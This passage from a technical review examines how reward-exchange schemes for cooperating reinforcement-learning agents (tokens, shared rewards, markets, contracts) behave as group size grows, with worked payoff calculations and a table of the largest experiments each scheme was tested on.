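| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 11 | 57% |
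| 50 | 8% |

Adding up all the tokens would avoid this, but the extra reward in the system could then grow with the square of the group size.

A related effect may explain why token values have to be more precise in larger groups. In the Coin experiments by Altmann and colleagues, the range of usable token values was narrower with six agents than with two, and a token of 1.5 had a larger advantage over a token of 1 with six agents than with four. Suppose there are at least three agents, value estimates are flat, the token value x is below 2, and an agent is next to a coin of another agent's colour. If the agent takes the coin, it gets 1 for the coin, x from a bystander's request and −x from the victim's rejection, a total of 1. If it leaves the coin alone, it gets 2x, unless a third agent steals the coin in the same step. The victim then rejects everybody's requests, and the agent that left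 the coin alone gets 0.

If such a theft happens with probability p, leaving the coin is worth 2x(1 − p) on average. Restraint therefore pays only when

x > 1 / (2(1 − p)).

| Chance p that someone else steals the coin | Smallest token that deters theft |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 |

The upper limit stays at 2, because a victim accepts any token that covers its loss of 2. With more agents around each coin, p rises and so does the lower limit, which narrows the range and raises the best token value. Above p = 0.75, no token value works. An agent's honesty depends on how honest the others already are, so cooperation is harder to start among many agents. The calculation leaves out changes in value estimates, so it explains the direction of the change better than its size.

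Agreeing on a token also seems to matter more in larger groups. AutoMATE, whose agents each set their own token, did well in the rescaled two-agent Coin game, but with six agents it did hardly better than naive learning. MATE with a fixed token of 1 learned fastest at first with six agents and then got worse.

Altmann and colleagues argue that DRIVE's penalties don't become diluted in larger populations. Under simple reward sharing, each agent's share in any one victim's reward shrinks as the group grows, but in DRIVE the worst-off neighbour determines the penalty. The penalty stays large, but an agent has less influence over it when it has more neighbours. When an agent with reward r sends a request, the responses add the smallest value of (neighbour's average − r), so r cancels out and leaves the poorest neighbour's average. With two agents, the poorest neighbour is the only one the agent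 can harm. With eleven neighbours, it may be one the agent has never affected, and harming any of the others makes no difference unless the harmed neighbour becomes the poorest.

### Bookkeeping and agreement

The balance sheet of debts in *Stochastic Market Games* has 12 entries for 4 agents, 240 for 16 and 9,900 for 100, so agents that take debts into account have more to observe as the group grows. With more than two agents, an agent can also owe several others at once. If it owes three others 1 each and then earns 1, the published rules don't specify who gets paid.

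Unanimous agreement becomes harder too. In the scheme by Kölle and colleagues, each agent proposes what share of its own reward agents should keep, and the highest proposal applies to all. With random proposals, each agent keeps 69% of its own reward in a group of two and 96% in a group of ten. The group of ten would therefore start training with almost nothing shared, although larger groups usually need to share more. Formal contracts have the same weakness. If each agent wrongly refuses a good contract one time in twenty, a contract that 7 others must accept passes 70% of the time, and one that 49 others must accept passes 8% of the time.

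An outside party could calculate the right transfers instead, but the calculation quickly becomes slow as agents are added. Willis and colleagues' solver took 86 seconds for 17 players and roughly three times as long for each extra player. At that rate, it would take about six and a half days for 25 players and over four years for 30. Chen and colleagues' side payments depend on the value of every possible coalition, and 20 agents can form more than a million. Both methods could be much faster in games with a convenient structure, such as a ring where each agent affects only the next.

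### Harm outside the neighbourhood

Small neighbourhoods reduce the number of messages and make tokens more informative, but an agent then gets no feedback about harm it causes to agents outside its neighbourhood.

Suppose agent 1 in Harvest stands next to the last apple of a patch and can see agent 2, who has no interest in that patch. Agent 3 is out of sight but would come to harvest there later. Taking the apple gives agent 1 a reward of 1. Leaving it lets the patch recover, which gives agent 3 a reward of 3. With MATE, x = 1 and otherwise flat value estimates, agent 1's shaped reward depends on who is in view:

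| Agents in view | Agent 1 takes the apple | Agent 1 leaves the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |

If agent 3 is in view and knows what the patch is worth, its expectations fall by 3 when agent 1 takes the apple. It then rejects agent 1's request, which makes leaving the apple the better choice. If only agent 2 is in view, it acknowledges agent 1's request either way, so the tokens make no difference and the group loses 2. When agent 3 later finds the patch bare, it may reject a request from whichever agent is nearby.

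Sharing reward between neighbours leaves the same gap. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that agents further away can still affect an agent's future by changing the states it will encounter, and most of the harm in a commons happens this way. A share is also a claim only on environment reward, so if agent 1 has a share in agent 2 and agent 2 has one in agent 3, agent 1 still has no stake in agent 3. Even if shares were claims on shaped reward, two shares of a quarter would give agent 1 only about a sixteenth of agent 3's reward of 3. That is about 0.19, which is too little to make agent 1 give up the apple.

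How much this matters depends on the environment. Where an action's effect fades quickly with distance, neighbours bear most of the harm and local exchange can work well, as Willis and colleagues found for a circle in which effects halve with each step. Traffic lights are probably similar, since a badly timed light mostly affects the next few junctions. Local exchange is much less suited to an apple patch that agents visit at different times.

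A formal contract can cover distant victims because it names the harmful act, such as eating an apple with few others nearby, whether or not the victim is present. But someone has to observe the act wherever it happens, and everyone has to sign. Widening the neighbourhood also reaches more victims, but it weakens the token signals. Phan and colleagues say they did not study neighbourhood size systematically, so the best size isn't known even for their own games.

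### How many agents the experiments used

| Scheme | Largest test | Advantage over learners without the scheme as the group grew |
|---|---|---|
| Action and shareholder markets, *Stochastic Market Games* | 16 agents | Held: a market gave the highest total at every size |
| Negotiated shares, Kölle and colleagues | 3 agents | Shrank: the total fell from about 11 with two agents to about 7 with three, on a larger map |
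| Imposed shares, Willis and colleagues | 7 agents | Grew in Harvest: groups of up to four needed no sharing |
| Learned weights in LToS, Yi and colleagues | 50 agents | Held in Jungle against fixed shares and DGN; ahead of independent Q-learners with 20 agents there, and with 33 and 36 in traffic |
| Learned weights in D3C, Gemp and colleagues | 5 agents with reinforcement learning, 10 with exact gradients | Little left to gain with ten, because their Prisoner's Dilemma becomes milder with more players |
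| Tokens in MATE, Phan and colleagues | 12 agents | Grew in Harvest: none with six agents, clear with twelve |
| Tokens in MEDIATE, Altmann and colleagues | 6 agents | Held in Coin; no clear advantage in Harvest |
| Reward differences in DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues | 12 agents | Held in Coin from two to four agents; Harvest has only one size |
| Formal contracts, Christoffersen and colleagues | 8 agents | Mostly held, though MOCA fell behind a central controller in the public goods game |
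| One-sided gifts, Belzner and colleagues | 100 agents, which don't learn a policy | Grew for the group, but agents that gave nothing earned more |

In several games, exchanging reward helped more as the group grew, because selfish learners did worse and left more room for improvement. These results don't support a general claim that it stops working in larger groups.

The results are hard to interpret because most of the tests changed the amount of crowding along with the number of agents. In Jungle, for example, Yi and colleagues kept the map at 30 by 30 cells and added food in proportion to the agents, so food was closer in the larger groups. The average reward of LToS agents rose from 0.71 with 10 agents to 0.86 with 20 and 0.91 with 50. The rough estimate of the best possible reward also rose, from 0.93 with 10 agents to 0.97 with 50. LToS therefore went from 76% to 94% of the estimated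 best, but this doesn't show whether learning to share or the game itself became easier. A cleaner test would enlarge the map with the group to keep the number of agents per cell constant.

Newer protocols haven't gone beyond these sizes. DRIVE, from January 2026, was tested with at most 12 agents, and SI-MATE, also from 2026, with four. The network in the work of Duan, Lu and Xuan is much larger, with 167 traffic junctions, but its agents add their neighbours' rewards to their own at a fixed discount and don't decide how much to share. None of these experiments had hundreds of learning agents trading shares, paying for actions or exchanging tokens.

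Research on very large populations often models a summary of the group instead of each agent. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) builds on mean-field reinforcement learning, in which an agent responds to the distribution of the whole population and not to particular individuals. Since even that distribution can be too complex to model, the method learns a compressed version of it. With the same network size and training budget, this improved reward prediction and produced better equilibrium policies. However, the agents don't exchange rewards, and a good equilibrium policy can still leave everyone in a social dilemma. The approach is also hard to combine with the schemes above, because a payment for an action has to reach the agent that performed it, and a summary of the population doesn't identify that agent. Offers to whole groups would fit better, because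 a payer would only need to know how many agents performed the action.

Evolutionary game theory also studies incentives in whole populations, where strategies spread when they earn more than average. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models a population of cooperators, defectors, agents that punish others and agents that reward others. An outside institution can reward or punish any of these types. It may even punish agents that reward others, because it may regard private rewards as bribery. In the experiments with learning agents, no institution decides which private payments are acceptable.
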